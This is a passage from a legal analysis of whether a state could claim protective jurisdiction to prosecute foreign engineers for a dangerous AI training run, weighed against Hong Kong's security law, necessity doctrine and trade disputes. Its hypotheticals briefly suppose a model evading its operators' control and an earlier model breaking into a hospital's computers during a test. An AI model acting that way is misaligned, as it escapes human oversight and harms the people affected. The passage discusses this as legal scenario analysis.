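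Courts have hardly tested the claim over foreigners. Resar finds that the vast majority of prosecutions under China's extraterritorial laws have been of Chinese citizens for what they did in China. The nearest case she describes is that of Mika Yuen, a student jailed for two months in 2023 over social media posts she had made in Japan. The charge was sedition, an older offence. The court accepted that few people had noticed the posts, but thought they might later "subtly incite" others to separatism. Yuen was from Hong Kong, so the case could have rested on her nationality instead of the protective principle, and her lawyer did not contest jurisdiction.

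Other governments split over the law. At the UN Human Rights Council in 2020, Britain read out a statement criticizing it on behalf of 27 countries, while Cuba led 53 in support. Cambodia's deputy prime minister, Hor Namhong, said that China had "full legal rights" to pass the law. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany suspended their extradition agreements with Hong Kong. Resar lists Portugal, the Czech Republic, South Korea, India, the Philippines, Singapore, South Africa and Sri Lanka among the countries that kept theirs.

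These reactions are weaker evidence of custom than they seem from the numbers alone. China's supporters mainly defended its right to legislate for Hong Kong, which does not imply a right to regulate conduct abroad. Its critics mainly objected on human rights grounds and said little about the rules of jurisdiction. A country that kept its extradition agreement has not promised to hand over people charged under Article 38, because such agreements usually require dual criminality and exclude political offences.

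Article 38 of Hong Kong's National Security Law is an embarrassing precedent for a state that wants to outlaw foreign training runs. If the training took place in the United States, US lawyers could say that the claim rested on the theory China uses against dissidents. If it took place in China, the claiming state could quote Chinese officials, who have argued that a threatened state may punish foreigners for conduct that is lawful where it happens. Those statements would make it awkward for China to object, but the theory would remain just as open to abuse.

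### How governments could misuse an AI offence

A government could use an AI offence to hold back a foreign competitor. Suppose a country's leading company trains its models with slightly less computing power than a foreign rival. The legislature could set the offence's threshold between the two levels and describe it as the point at which training endangers the nation. Even without a conviction, a warrant for the rival's chief engineer, issued a week before a product launch, would keep her from travelling and might worry investors.

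Even when prosecutors bring a case in good faith, their government may be tempted to bargain with it. After Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States in 2018, President Trump suggested that the case might form part of a trade deal.

The claiming state in the hypothetical case has no frontier company to protect, which makes its accusation more credible. But every state could use the rule it wants. Criddle argues that laws that apply abroad have long allowed powerful states to dominate weaker ones, and he counts the European Union's AI law among those that constrain companies elsewhere. If a small country established the precedent against a powerful one, the United States or China could then use it against a laboratory in a small country.

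The offence could also widen. A law that starts with superintelligence needs a practical definition, and officials will want power to update it as the technology changes. Such a power can become very broad, as it has in Hong Kong. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* reports that in June 2026 the government bypassed the legislature and gave the city's leader authority to designate any criminal act a national security case, which can deprive the accused of the usual right to bail.

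The idea of security has widened in the same way. Resar counts at least twelve Chinese statutes that apply abroad under the protective principle, most of them passed since 2019, on subjects including data and securities trading. China's official list of security interests includes "cultural security", and its 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A government with that view of security could justify a law by the risk of human extinction, then use it to prosecute a foreign developer because it considered a chatbot's account of the country's history a threat to the state.

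Openly released models, whose weights anyone can download, would be especially exposed. Suppose a law prohibits models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and counts earlier training by other people. A student downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and adjusts it using 10²⁰ more, which is about three days' work for one chip at 400 trillion operations a second. The student would count as the developer of a prohibited system after adding one part in 200,000 to its computation. A prosecutor who wanted to stop people sharing models could choose among thousands of such students. A careful legislature would count only the computation that each person added, though that might let a company divide a dangerous training run among several subsidiaries.

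Researchers who publish their work would risk prosecution too. A paper on making training more efficient also helps readers who are trying to build a superintelligence. The British draft bill covers activities designed to help others develop one. The word "designed" would protect most academics, but a government could leave it out of its own law. A government could also prosecute someone who exposed a flaw in the safeguards of a model that its ministries used.

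Host states might regard such publications as protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software. Even if no extradition request succeeded, a warrant might lead a researcher to avoid conferences abroad or leave a result unpublished. Such warrants would be self-defeating for a government worried about AI, because much of the public evidence of danger comes from researchers who test models and publish what they find.

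### Telling misuse from proper use

None of this refutes the protective principle. Dictatorships use territorial jurisdiction to jail their critics at home, and nobody concludes that states should give that up. Punishing people who forge a country's banknotes is as reasonable as it was before the Nazis relied on the same principle. In 1935, as dictatorships spread across Europe, Harvard Research attributed much of the opposition to "a fear that its practical application may lead to inadmissible results", not to any objection to the idea itself.

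But the reply is a good reason to keep a power that states need against forgers and spies, and a weaker reason to extend it to a lawful industry, as the claiming state wants to do. When other governments decide whether to accept the extension, they may fairly consider who else would use it. The claiming state therefore needs to show how its case differs from the abuses.

The broadcaster and the student in Japan were dangerous, if at all, only because they might persuade other people. The harm from losing control of an AI would not depend on persuading anyone, and it would kill the government's opponents along with its supporters. Even people who despise the government could recognise that injury, whereas only believers in Nazi ideology could recognise an injury to racial purity. By this measure, a law against dangerous training runs is much easier to justify than Article 38, but a law against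 models that insult the president is not.

The claiming state's earlier behaviour would also help show whether its fear was real, as American behaviour did in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*. A government that really feared the run would normally have raised the danger with the host state before charging anybody, and could point to new evidence if it had tolerated similar runs in the past. It would also have banned such runs at home, though a ban is weak evidence from a country with no frontier company. Refusing to let its ministries use the resulting model would be stronger evidence. A government may reasonably use today's models while fearing the next one, but buying the new model after prosecuting the engineers who built it would be hard to reconcile with that fear.

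The terms on which the government would drop the case are also evidence of its motive. If it asks for outside testing or better safeguards, its motive is probably safety. The host state would be right to suspect extortion if the government would settle for cheaper chips or a new data centre in its own territory.

Finally, a sincere government could offer to let an international court decide the dispute, as France and Turkey agreed to do over the *Lotus*. The host state might well refuse. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction while the *Nicaragua* case was under way, and China has no such acceptance in force. But a claiming state with good evidence would risk little by making the offer, and a government that insisted on being the only judge of whether its fears were justified could not make it.

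## Tests proposed to limit the principle, applied to a training run

A claiming state could show good faith by accepting a limit written by others. The Harvard draft of 1935 allows jurisdiction only to protect a short list of interests, and exempts anyone who was exercising a guaranteed liberty. In 2014 the lawyer Noah Bialostozky proposed treating protective jurisdiction as an emergency measure, excused only by a grave and imminent threat. In 2025 Resar, then a student at Yale Law School, proposed comparing the state's law with other countries' laws and requiring a tie between the state and the accused. None of these proposals binds a court. A claim over the training run would probably satisfy the Harvard draft but fail Bialostozky's and Resar's tests.

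### The Harvard draft's guaranteed liberties

The list of interests in Articles 7 and 8 of the draft is closed, so a government could not defend a law by citing a new interest such as "cultural security", though it could try to argue that the same interest falls under "security". The claim over the training run also has to rest on security, and it satisfies this limit if the evidence of danger is good enough.

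The exception for liberties is harder to apply. Under it, a state has no jurisdiction over a foreigner who acted "in exercise of a liberty guaranteed the alien by the law of the place". Harvard Research admitted that this did not restate existing practice. It was a compromise between states that claimed wide protective jurisdiction and those, such as Britain and the United States, that relied more on territorial jurisdiction. The drafters wanted to restrict the use of laws like Italy's 1930 penal code against people in countries with a free press. Under that code, anyone who spread exaggerated news in wartime that could depress the public spirit faced at least five years' penal servitude.

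The individual has a complete defence if a constitution, a statute or an authoritative court decision guarantees the liberty to do the act, but not if local law merely fails to prohibit it. The drafters thought that punishing him when the liberty is guaranteed would "victimize" him for something the host state should answer for.

If the host state permits the training run only in the sense that it has no law on the subject, the engineers would have no defence under Article 7. A licence would help them more, because the drafters accepted ordinary legislation as a source of guarantees, and a statute might entitle any developer that meets its conditions to go ahead. But a guarantee ought to restrain the government too, and a government can often withdraw a licence. A host state that examines and licenses frontier training still gives its companies a better defence than one that ignores the danger.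 This is slightly odd but defensible, because the first government has at least considered the risk.

If the host state were the United States, the company would probably cite the First Amendment and rulings, such as *Junger*, that protect encryption code as speech. Critics of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, argued that model weights resemble code, so a law against distributing them is censorship. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay on the American law and national security website Lawfare, describes this objection and calls it "quite weak", although the essay's contributors disagreed about the bill's merits.

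The legal scholar Salib argues that a model differs from ordinary software because people do not write its code. The system learns it during training, and the result is too complex for anyone to interpret, so its makers cannot specify or predict in any detail what it will produce. It is therefore hard to regard the resulting set of numbers as anyone's speech. Another Lawfare essay argues instead that language models have "a clear claim" to be pure speech, which American courts protect most strongly. It concedes that the point is contestable and that governments may still regulate AI systems.

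The claiming state wants to punish the computation that creates a model, which might not be speech even if the model is. The company could reply that courts also protect the means of speaking. In 1983, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used. But American governments may restrict conduct for reasons unrelated to what anyone is expressing, such as preventing a catastrophe.

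A recent ruling on California's training-data law does little to settle whether a ban on training a model would be constitutional in the United States. The law requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reprints the decision, in which the court found the law probably constitutional and saw no sign of a plan "to regulate or censor models" according to their data. A duty to describe a model's training is much milder than a ban on training it. A judge in the claiming state would therefore have to predict how American courts would rule on the constitutionality of a ban.

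Montana has come closer to the kind of guarantee the drafters had in mind. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The legislature found this right in the free-expression and property clauses of the state constitution. Schmauch's *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, an announcement from the state senate's Republicans, includes the line "Computation is speech".

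If the data centre were in Montana, the company would have an arguable defence, since Article 7 refers to the law of the place and the Act is legislation in force. But the Act binds only the state government and local authorities, and it does not override federal law, so Congress could still ban the run. Even Montana could restrict the run for an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public" that milder measures could not secure. Preventing a national disaster would qualify if the danger were real, so the argument about liberty would depend on the evidence of that danger.

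New Hampshire has considered similar protection but has not adopted it. Its House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *New Hampshire General Court Constitutional Amendment 6*, 2026), and a separate bill did not become law either (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026).

Resar objects that the exception makes legislatures monitor one another's criminal codes and pass "blocking statutes" to protect their residents. With AI, the greater worry is that a host state might be eager to pass one. A single sentence guaranteeing a right to train models would protect its whole industry, however dangerous the next run was. Article 14 of the draft also bars a state from punishing a foreigner for an act that local law required, so a host government could protect the engineers by legally ordering the run. The drafters would answer that the two governments should then settle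 the matter between themselves. That is fair to the engineers, but it leaves the claiming state unable to use its criminal law when the host state is most determined to go ahead.

### Bialostozky's test and the plea of necessity

Bialostozky's article, *Extraterritoriality and National Security*, starts from the opposite presumption. As Resar summarises it, a state acts unlawfully when it applies its law abroad on security grounds, unless it faces a "grave" and "imminent" threat and responds in a "proportionate" way. The test is modelled on self-defence and necessity, which excuse conduct that international law would otherwise prohibit. Napoleonic France, the first country to put protective jurisdiction in its criminal code, had already defended it as *légitime défense*, or legitimate defence.

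Necessity is the closer model, because the company has not attacked anyone. Under Article 25 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the state's act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it infringes, or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation it wants to break excludes that excuse.

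One of the Commission's historical examples involved a law applied to foreigners. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas because unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate the fur seals. Its foreign minister told the British ambassador that the ban was a precaution under exceptional circumstances, and offered to negotiate a lasting settlement. This example supports the state claiming jurisdiction, although no other country governed that part of the sea. It was also known when the danger would begin, since the hunting season was about to open.

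The leading judgment on necessity, the International Court of Justice's 1997 decision in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, concerns a danger whose timing was uncertain. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, fearing serious environmental damage. One fear was that the dam at Nagymaros would reduce the flow to wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia inherited the dispute, and Hungary argued before the Court that necessity had excused it for stopping work.

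The court accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but rejected the plea. A state must establish that a peril exists, even though the harm has not happened yet, and fearing that there might be one is not enough. The peril must also be "imminent", meaning immediate or close, which requires much more than possibility. The court found the dangers at Nagymaros too uncertain. Hungary also had other remedies, such as adding gravel to the river to replace what the current carried away, or purifying river water for Budapest. Their higher cost did not make stopping the project the only way. Both governments had filed a great deal of scientific evidence, but the court did not need to decide whose was better.

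The court did say that a peril far in the future may still be imminent if its arrival is no less "certain and inevitable" for being far off. So a danger can be imminent even if its date is uncertain. If engineers could prove that an upstream dam was bound to collapse within the next fifty years, the country below it could show that the peril was imminent without naming the year.

The claiming state cannot show that the catastrophe will happen. Suppose it could prove a 1 per cent chance, spread evenly over ten years, that the run will lead to a loss of control. The chance in any one month would be about one in 12,000, and there would be a 99 per cent chance that the run caused no such disaster in the decade. The expected deaths might still be enormous, but that is evidence of the threat's gravity, which is a separate condition. The standard in the Commission's commentary is slightly less strict,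 allowing some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the peril. Today's evidence about an individual training run would hardly meet that standard either.

Some lawyers read "imminent" more loosely in the law of self-defence. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments should consider the probability and scale of an attack and whether they would have another good opportunity to stop it. The claiming state could argue that the four months of training are its last chance, because a finished model might escape or thieves might copy it. But a company can normally test, confine or delete a model after training. The state would need evidence that this model might become uncontrollable before anyone could take those steps. Bethlehem was also writing about armed groups that intended to attack.

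The claim does better on proportionality. Passing a criminal law is mild compared with sabotaging a data centre, and a fine would be easier to defend than life imprisonment. But Article 25 also requires the measure to be the only way to avert the danger, which is hard to say of a statute the state cannot enforce where the run takes place. The state would first have to try negotiation and whatever defences it could build at home, even if they cost more.

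Another problem with using necessity for criminal law is that the excuse lasts only as long as the peril does. By the time the police arrest the visiting engineer, two years after the run, the company may have tested the model, found it harmless and replaced it. Her trial would then avert no danger. Necessity therefore suits a temporary order to stop training better than a prosecution, which usually comes afterwards. The Commission's articles also leave open whether a state that relies on necessity must pay for the losses it causes.

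Resar thinks Bialostozky's terms are as easy to manipulate as "essential interests". Governments have stretched "imminent" to fight terrorism, and the Chinese government has already compared its laws on conduct abroad to self-defence. That is a fair criticism of how governments use the words, but the Danube judgment shows that a court can apply them strictly. A more serious objection is that the test would rule out much of what existing law allows, including the uses of the principle that other states least dispute. The false name on Khalje's visa application was not a grave and imminent threat to the United States, and neither is a single forged banknote.

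### Resar's comparison with other states

Resar's test has two parts, both of which the state must pass. The first requires it to show that the foreign conduct really threatens its essential interests. The main evidence is whether most states, or at least many, criminalize the same conduct and apply that law abroad. Resar takes the idea from trade law. Austria once cited defence to justify restricting penicillin imports, and an international trade panel recommended ending the restrictions, partly because other countries managed without them.

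The comparison must cover each law's details as well as its name. Most countries punish espionage, for example, but China's law also covers buying unclassified documents "related to" national security. Resar finds no widespread practice of punishing such purchases, so this part of the Chinese law fails the test. If few states regulate the conduct, the presumption is against applying the law abroad. One reason is that a foreign law intrudes less on the host state and the accused when it matches local law.

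States do not generally make frontier training a crime, at home or abroad. Existing laws mostly assume that training will continue. California requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and New York's RAISE Act is similar, according to another Lawfare essay. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to LexisNexis' *NY's New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025). The European Union's rules apply to foreign companies that put their models on its market, so they rest on a territorial link.

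A claiming state could move closer to this practice by requiring foreign developers only to publish a safety framework. But these governments regulate companies that have some connection to them, and the company in the hypothetical case has no connection to the claiming state.

Resar recognises that practice may not exist yet for a new threat, and allows three substitutes. The first is a transparent process in which the state takes other governments' views into account. Sweden, for example, remained open to consultations with the affected countries when it restricted shoe imports in 1975. The claiming state could circulate a draft law, invite the host state's objections and amend it in response. This is the easiest part of Resar's test for the claiming state to arrange. Resar does not say how many governments must take part, or whether the process counts if the host state refuses to join.

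The state could also argue that the training run closely resembles a threat that countries already regulate abroad, as a new cyber threat might resemble terrorism. The weapons laws offer the most obvious comparison, but the company is not knowingly making a weapon. The analogy would be closer if the offence were limited to continuing a run after dangerous test results, though it would still be strained for a company that was trying to make the model safe.

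The last substitute is evidence of effects inside the claiming state. The present run has had none, but an earlier model from the same company might have, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers there during a test. That incident would connect the company's work to the state's interests without relying on a prediction, though it would not prove that the new run was dangerous.

Resar introduces the substitutes as separate ways to defend a law but later lists them together, joined by "and", so it is not quite clear whether one is enough. If it is, the claiming state might pass the first part of the test with a careful consultation, but if the state needs all three, it fails. The more natural reading is that each substitute adds some weight, which would make the state's claim weak but possible to improve.

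### The tie between the state and the accused

In the second part of the test, which concerns the person, Resar first asks whether the individual can actually harm the state's essential interests or is trying to. Taken alone, this question might help the claiming state, which believes that the engineers can harm its essential interests. But Resar also requires a link between the individual and the state. Someone who forges French money in Spain, for example, has created a link with France and Spain but not with Germany.

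Resar finds examples of such links in older cases. In *Rex v. Neumann* (1946), a South African court tried a German national for treason committed abroad. He lived permanently in South Africa, had joined its armed forces and sworn allegiance, and had left only temporarily. In *Nottebohm* (1955), the International Court of Justice looked beyond a man's formal citizenship and considered where he lived and worked, where his family was and which country he was attached to. On this approach, residence, property, business, military service or the use of a passport could each help link a foreigner to a state.

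A person with few earlier connections to a state can also create a link by doing something with reasonably foreseeable effects there, as in immigration fraud. The company and its staff have no connections to the claiming state, so it would have to rely on foreseeable effects. That argument is as doubtful here as under the effects principle, and it would link the engineers to every other country, whereas the forger in Spain is linked to two countries. The claim therefore very probably fails this test.

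The claim to jurisdiction could survive if the developer sold subscriptions in the claiming state. Resar would allow a data-protection law to reach foreign firms that offer goods or services inside the state, but not a firm that merely handles its citizens' data as an intermediary. By the same reasoning, those sales would give the developer a tie to the state, and many leading AI companies sell their products around the world. But the law might then cover only the company and its managers, because an engineer who has never dealt with a foreign customer does not obviously acquire a tie to each country where the company has customers.

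The main objection to Resar's test is that it favours whatever states already do. The first state to recognise a new danger has no practice to cite. Napoleonic France would have had the same problem when it codified protective jurisdiction. The substitutes reduce the problem, but the governments whose practice and views count include those that profit from frontier AI. Resar also accepts that a state able to show common practice may no longer need protective jurisdiction, because the host state will often have banned the conduct already. Resar would prefer states to act together against threats to everyone.

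That is a drawback if the danger is close. But the presumption in favour of common practice also stops a government from inventing a threat and prosecuting foreigners over it before anyone else has agreed that it exists.

### What an engineer could have known

The tests by Harvard Research and Bialostozky mostly concern relations between states. The defendant could separately object that nobody could have expected her to follow the claiming state's law. She lives in the host state, had never visited the claiming state before her arrest and cannot read its language. The claiming state may have written to the company's directors, but they may not have shown her the letter.

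Colangelo describes the unfairness as subjecting someone to a law "he could not reasonably have expected would govern his behavior". Courts sometimes require little foresight from defendants. Monzer al-Kassar, a Syrian arms dealer living in Spain, agreed to sell weapons to US government informants, believing they were Colombian guerrillas planning to attack Americans. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in 2011, holding that defendants need not have known that an American court could try them, as long as they would reasonably have understood that their conduct was criminal and could lead to prosecution somewhere.

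That reasoning works for gun-runners and forgers, who know they are breaking some state's law even if they can't name the statute, but not for an engineer doing a lawful job for a well-known company. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) notes that the United States may not apply a criminal statute abroad in breach of due process. If the claiming state followed the same approach, it would have trouble convicting her even under its own law.

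The claiming state could remove much of the unfairness by drafting its law carefully. As well as giving a year's notice, it could publish the law in the host state's language and prosecute only people who had received a personal warning and had the authority to stop the run. The directors would then have known exactly what the law forbade, and the engineer would be safe from prosecution. The state could also copy protections from the Harvard draft. Article 12 forbids trying a foreigner who is not in custody, because Harvard Research thought trials in the defendant's absence were too likely to be "arbitrary and unfair". Article 13 forbids a second trial for substantially the same acts after another country has acquitted the defendant on the merits.

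But a warning gives the engineer no say in the law. Criddle argues that a law for people abroad violates their right to self-determination if it subjects them to rules they have not freely endorsed. On that view, the law would be wrong even with perfect notice, because the people of the host state never agreed to let the claiming state's parliament regulate their data centres. The claiming state can fairly reply that its 50 million people never agreed to the risk either. The two complaints are not quite equal, though, because the law certainly restricts the engineer's freedom, while the danger to the 50 million is in dispute.

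The table shows how the training run fares at each step, and one change in the facts that would reverse the result.

| Test | Step | Result for the training run | Change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Research | A listed interest | Probably passes, as a threat to security | The state complains only of lost markets or prestige |
| Harvard Research | No guaranteed liberty | Passes, because permission alone is not a guarantee | The host state's constitution, statutes or courts guarantee a right to train |
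| Bialostozky | Grave threat | Passes if the probability is credible | Outside testers show that the model lacks the feared abilities |
| Bialostozky | Imminent threat | Fails | The model is already evading its operators' control and the company carries on |
| Bialostozky | Proportionate response | Probably passes for a fine | The penalty is life imprisonment for junior staff |
| Article 25 (necessity) | Only way to avert the danger | Fails | The host state refuses to act, no other defence could work, and the law would stop the run |
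| Resar | Common practice | Fails | Most states punish the same conduct, including when foreigners do it abroad |
| Resar | Substitutes for practice | Weak | Many governments help to draft the law, and an earlier model has caused harm in the claiming state |
| Resar | Tie to the accused | Very probably fails | The company sells its models in the claiming state |
| Fair notice | The engineer | Fails | She received a personal warning and had the power to stop the run |

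## How other states would respond

Since no court or government has to apply these tests, whether the claim over the training run succeeded would depend mostly on how other governments reacted. They could protest, keep quiet, or pass similar laws.

### Protest, silence and imitation

The host state might respond to the claiming state's statute with a diplomatic note calling it unlawful. The claiming state's courts could still apply the statute, but the note would put the host state's rejection on record, making it harder to argue later that states agree on a new rule. The note would also help protect the host state under the persistent objector rule, by which a new custom does not bind a state that openly opposed it from the start and kept doing so. The host state could also cite the traditional view, described in Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020), that a state may regulate conduct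 abroad only in exceptional circumstances.

Silence can have the opposite effect. *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink 2022) quotes a passage in which the European Court of Human Rights accepts that a state may extend its jurisdiction into another country with that country's "consent, invitation or acquiescence". Acquiescence means accepting a claim by failing to object to it. But silence counts only if a government knew about the claim and had some reason to respond. If a foreign ministry ignored a small country's AI statute because nobody expected it to matter, its silence would be weak evidence that it accepted the claim.

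The claiming state might therefore wait years for a clear answer. Resar observes that the most heated disputes over such laws arise once a state detains and prosecutes a foreigner. A host state that had ignored the statute would probably object strongly when the police arrested the visiting engineer.

Other states that copy the law strengthen the claim, because they add to the practice from which custom forms and cannot easily protest against the original. But *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) notes that custom requires consistent practice and legal conviction among the states whose interests are specially affected. For frontier training, these certainly include the host states, so acceptance by the United States or China would count for more than copies of the law in a dozen countries with no AI companies. The claiming state could answer that a country facing destruction is specially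 affected too. That is a fair point, but it would apply to almost every country, and the host states would still count as specially affected.

The legal reason a government gives for its law also matters. Kurosaki cites the International Court of Justice's explanation in *Nicaragua* that a state can weaken a customary rule by claiming a right to act against it, but not merely by breaking it. A government that wants to extend the protective principle therefore has to rely on it openly. In two disputes that resemble the AI case, the United States relied on other legal grounds.

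### The Siberian pipeline

After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and blocked supplies of American equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the embargo to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even for equipment made entirely in Europe.

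The order also covered contracts that companies had already signed. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) explains that a European manufacturer would owe the Soviet Union damages for failing to deliver if it obeyed. A manufacturer that disobeyed risked criminal and civil penalties and could lose all its trade with the United States.

Britain's trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, told the House of Lords on 2 August that the embargo was "repugnant in international law", according to Hansard (1982). He used a 1980 statute on foreign interference with British trade to forbid four companies to comply, including John Brown Engineering in Clydebank, where unemployment was close to 20 per cent. France had already ordered its companies to defy the embargo. The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* reported that a Soviet freighter later left Glasgow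 with six of John Brown's turbines, which contained General Electric rotors and blades.

The European Community, which then had ten members, sent Washington its legal objections on 12 August. Its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) recognised two generally accepted bases of jurisdiction, territory and nationality. Neither supported the United States' claim, because the companies were incorporated in Europe and did their work there. The Community added that goods and technology have no nationality.

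The European Community then considered the protective principle, which it said had found "less than general acceptance". It took its definition from the *Restatement (Second)* but did not apply it to the pipeline. It concluded that the United States had not invoked the principle, because the Reagan administration had issued the rules under the foreign policy section of US export law, not the national security section. It also dismissed the effects principle, because sales from Europe to the Soviet Union had no direct and substantial effects in the United States.

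The remark about acceptance would be awkward for a state claiming jurisdiction, since it came from a body representing ten Western European countries. It is also surprising, because France, Germany and Italy had long claimed protective jurisdiction in their criminal codes. European governments were apparently willing to use the principle against spies and forgers but not to concede, when an American embargo was at issue, that it was generally accepted.

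The Community's other argument would do the claiming state less harm, because it was directed at Reagan's reliance on foreign policy. A state that said from the start that it feared for its survival would at least avoid that objection. The Community never had to say how it would answer a claim based on security, because Reagan had not made one.

A Dutch court considered this question in September 1982, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*. The Dutch subsidiary of an American company had refused to deliver goods because of the embargo. The court held that the protective principle did not cover the foreign policy interest behind the embargo, and ordered the subsidiary to honour its contract. It did not have to decide whether the principle would cover a real threat to national security.

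Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. In a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), he announced that the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy, to tighten controls on strategic goods, and to monitor financial dealings with Moscow. When reporters asked whether he had "caved in to the Europeans", he denied it. Minutes in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation archive show that Secretary of State George Shultz had wanted the allies to feel they were not negotiating under duress.

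Reagan also faced pressure at home. The head of the US Chamber of Commerce had criticised the embargo as unilateral and retroactive, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and a House committee later estimated that it had cost more than $850 million in exports. A claiming state with no AI industry would face no such pressure from its own companies, so it could keep its law in place more easily than Reagan could maintain the embargo.

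Neither side gave up its legal position. In 1983 Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, said that successive administrations had asserted jurisdiction over American subsidiaries and licensees abroad when substantial interests were at stake. The Europeans protested again that spring, when Reagan asked Congress to renew his export powers. Cogswell notes that lifting the sanctions ended any attempt to settle the legal question in court.

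The protests made it impossible for the United States to claim that other governments accepted the embargo, though they did not force it to admit that it had been wrong. Reagan also got part of what he wanted from the allies by negotiation, because he could offer to lift an embargo that was hurting European companies. A state that claimed jurisdiction under an AI statute it could not enforce would have much less to offer.

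European governments protested in similar terms against later American sanctions. In 1996 the United States passed laws penalising foreign companies for some dealings with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization and forbade European companies to comply with the laws. The two sides settled in 1997, but the dispute revived when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018. Voetelink finds that the European ban on compliance has been less effective than its supporters hoped. In a separate dispute, the threat of American sanctions led the Dutch-Swiss company Allseas to stop laying the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline almost immediately.

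Companies may therefore obey a foreign law that their own governments consider illegal. Companies outside the United States obey American sanctions because they need American customers and banks. A country of 50 million people with no links to a company could not count on it to comply.

America's ordinary controls on the resale of its technology cause few disputes with allies, even though their legal basis is doubtful. Voetelink attributes this to foreign buyers usually agreeing by contract to follow the rules. If he is right, the lack of protest reflects the buyers' consent and is poor evidence that governments accept the jurisdiction. The company in the hypothetical case has signed no contract with the claiming state.

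### The Huawei chip guidance

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that using the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025). Read literally, this meant that a Chinese engineer who trained a Chinese model on Ascend chips in Shanghai was breaking American law. No other official statement has come so close to claiming jurisdiction over a foreign training run.

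The department soon removed "anywhere in the world" from its press release but kept the guidance, which was more cautious. It warned of the risks of using advanced Chinese chips that were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls", as quoted by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. It covered advanced Chinese chips generally and named the Ascend models as examples, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

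Removing the phrase may have changed the guidance's tone more than its legal effect. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) says the department had put people and companies on notice in the United States and abroad. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, read the guidance as prohibiting anyone, American or not, from using, selling, exporting or financing the named chips (*US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025).

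The department relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods that they know were involved in a breach of the export regulations. According to The Decoder, the department based the link to the United States on its belief that Huawei's chips were designed with American technology or made on equipment that used American software. The European Community had rejected much the same theory in 1982, when it said that technology has no nationality.

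The claiming state could not make this argument, because that state supplies none of the company's chips or technology. The guidance would not give it a precedent for the protective principle either, because the department did not invoke that principle. Voetelink thinks the principle might justify some export controls on military and other sensitive goods, but not most of the American system, which covers many items that pose no danger to national security. His reasoning slightly favours a narrow AI offence over a broad one, though he was writing about exports, not about what foreigners do in their own country.

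China called the US announcement of guidance on Huawei Ascend chips "unilateral bullying" and urged the Commerce Department to withdraw the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). An expert quoted in *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025), an article in the state-run Global Times, called it "long-arm jurisdiction".

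On 21 May China's commerce ministry added that anyone who implemented the American measures, or helped to, might be violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law and would have to "bear corresponding legal responsibilities" (Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025)). Lord Cockfield had addressed four named companies in Britain, but the Chinese threat had no such limit. The United States could penalise a data-centre operator in a third country for using the chips, and China could penalise it for refusing them.

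The guidance therefore drew a clear protest within days, although the department had not prosecuted anyone over it. A host state with a large AI industry would probably protest before any arrest if a government it took seriously claimed jurisdiction.

Both disputes concerned trade, however, and governments may be more tolerant of criminal law. *An Appraisal of the Legitimacy of Extraterritorial Jurisdiction in Criminal Law* (Lavers, 2005) finds that economic sanctions with effects abroad generally meet a hostile response, while laws that punish crimes abroad get a much warmer one. This may help the claiming state, which is proposing a criminal offence. But governments mostly welcome such laws when they also want the conduct punished. A host state that had permitted the training run would see a ban on it as more like a trade restriction than a law against murder.

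### How governments would probably react

No government has yet had to respond to a claim of jurisdiction over AI training under the protective principle, so any account of how governments would respond is a prediction. The best evidence is what they have recently said about who should control AI and how they have treated similar claims.

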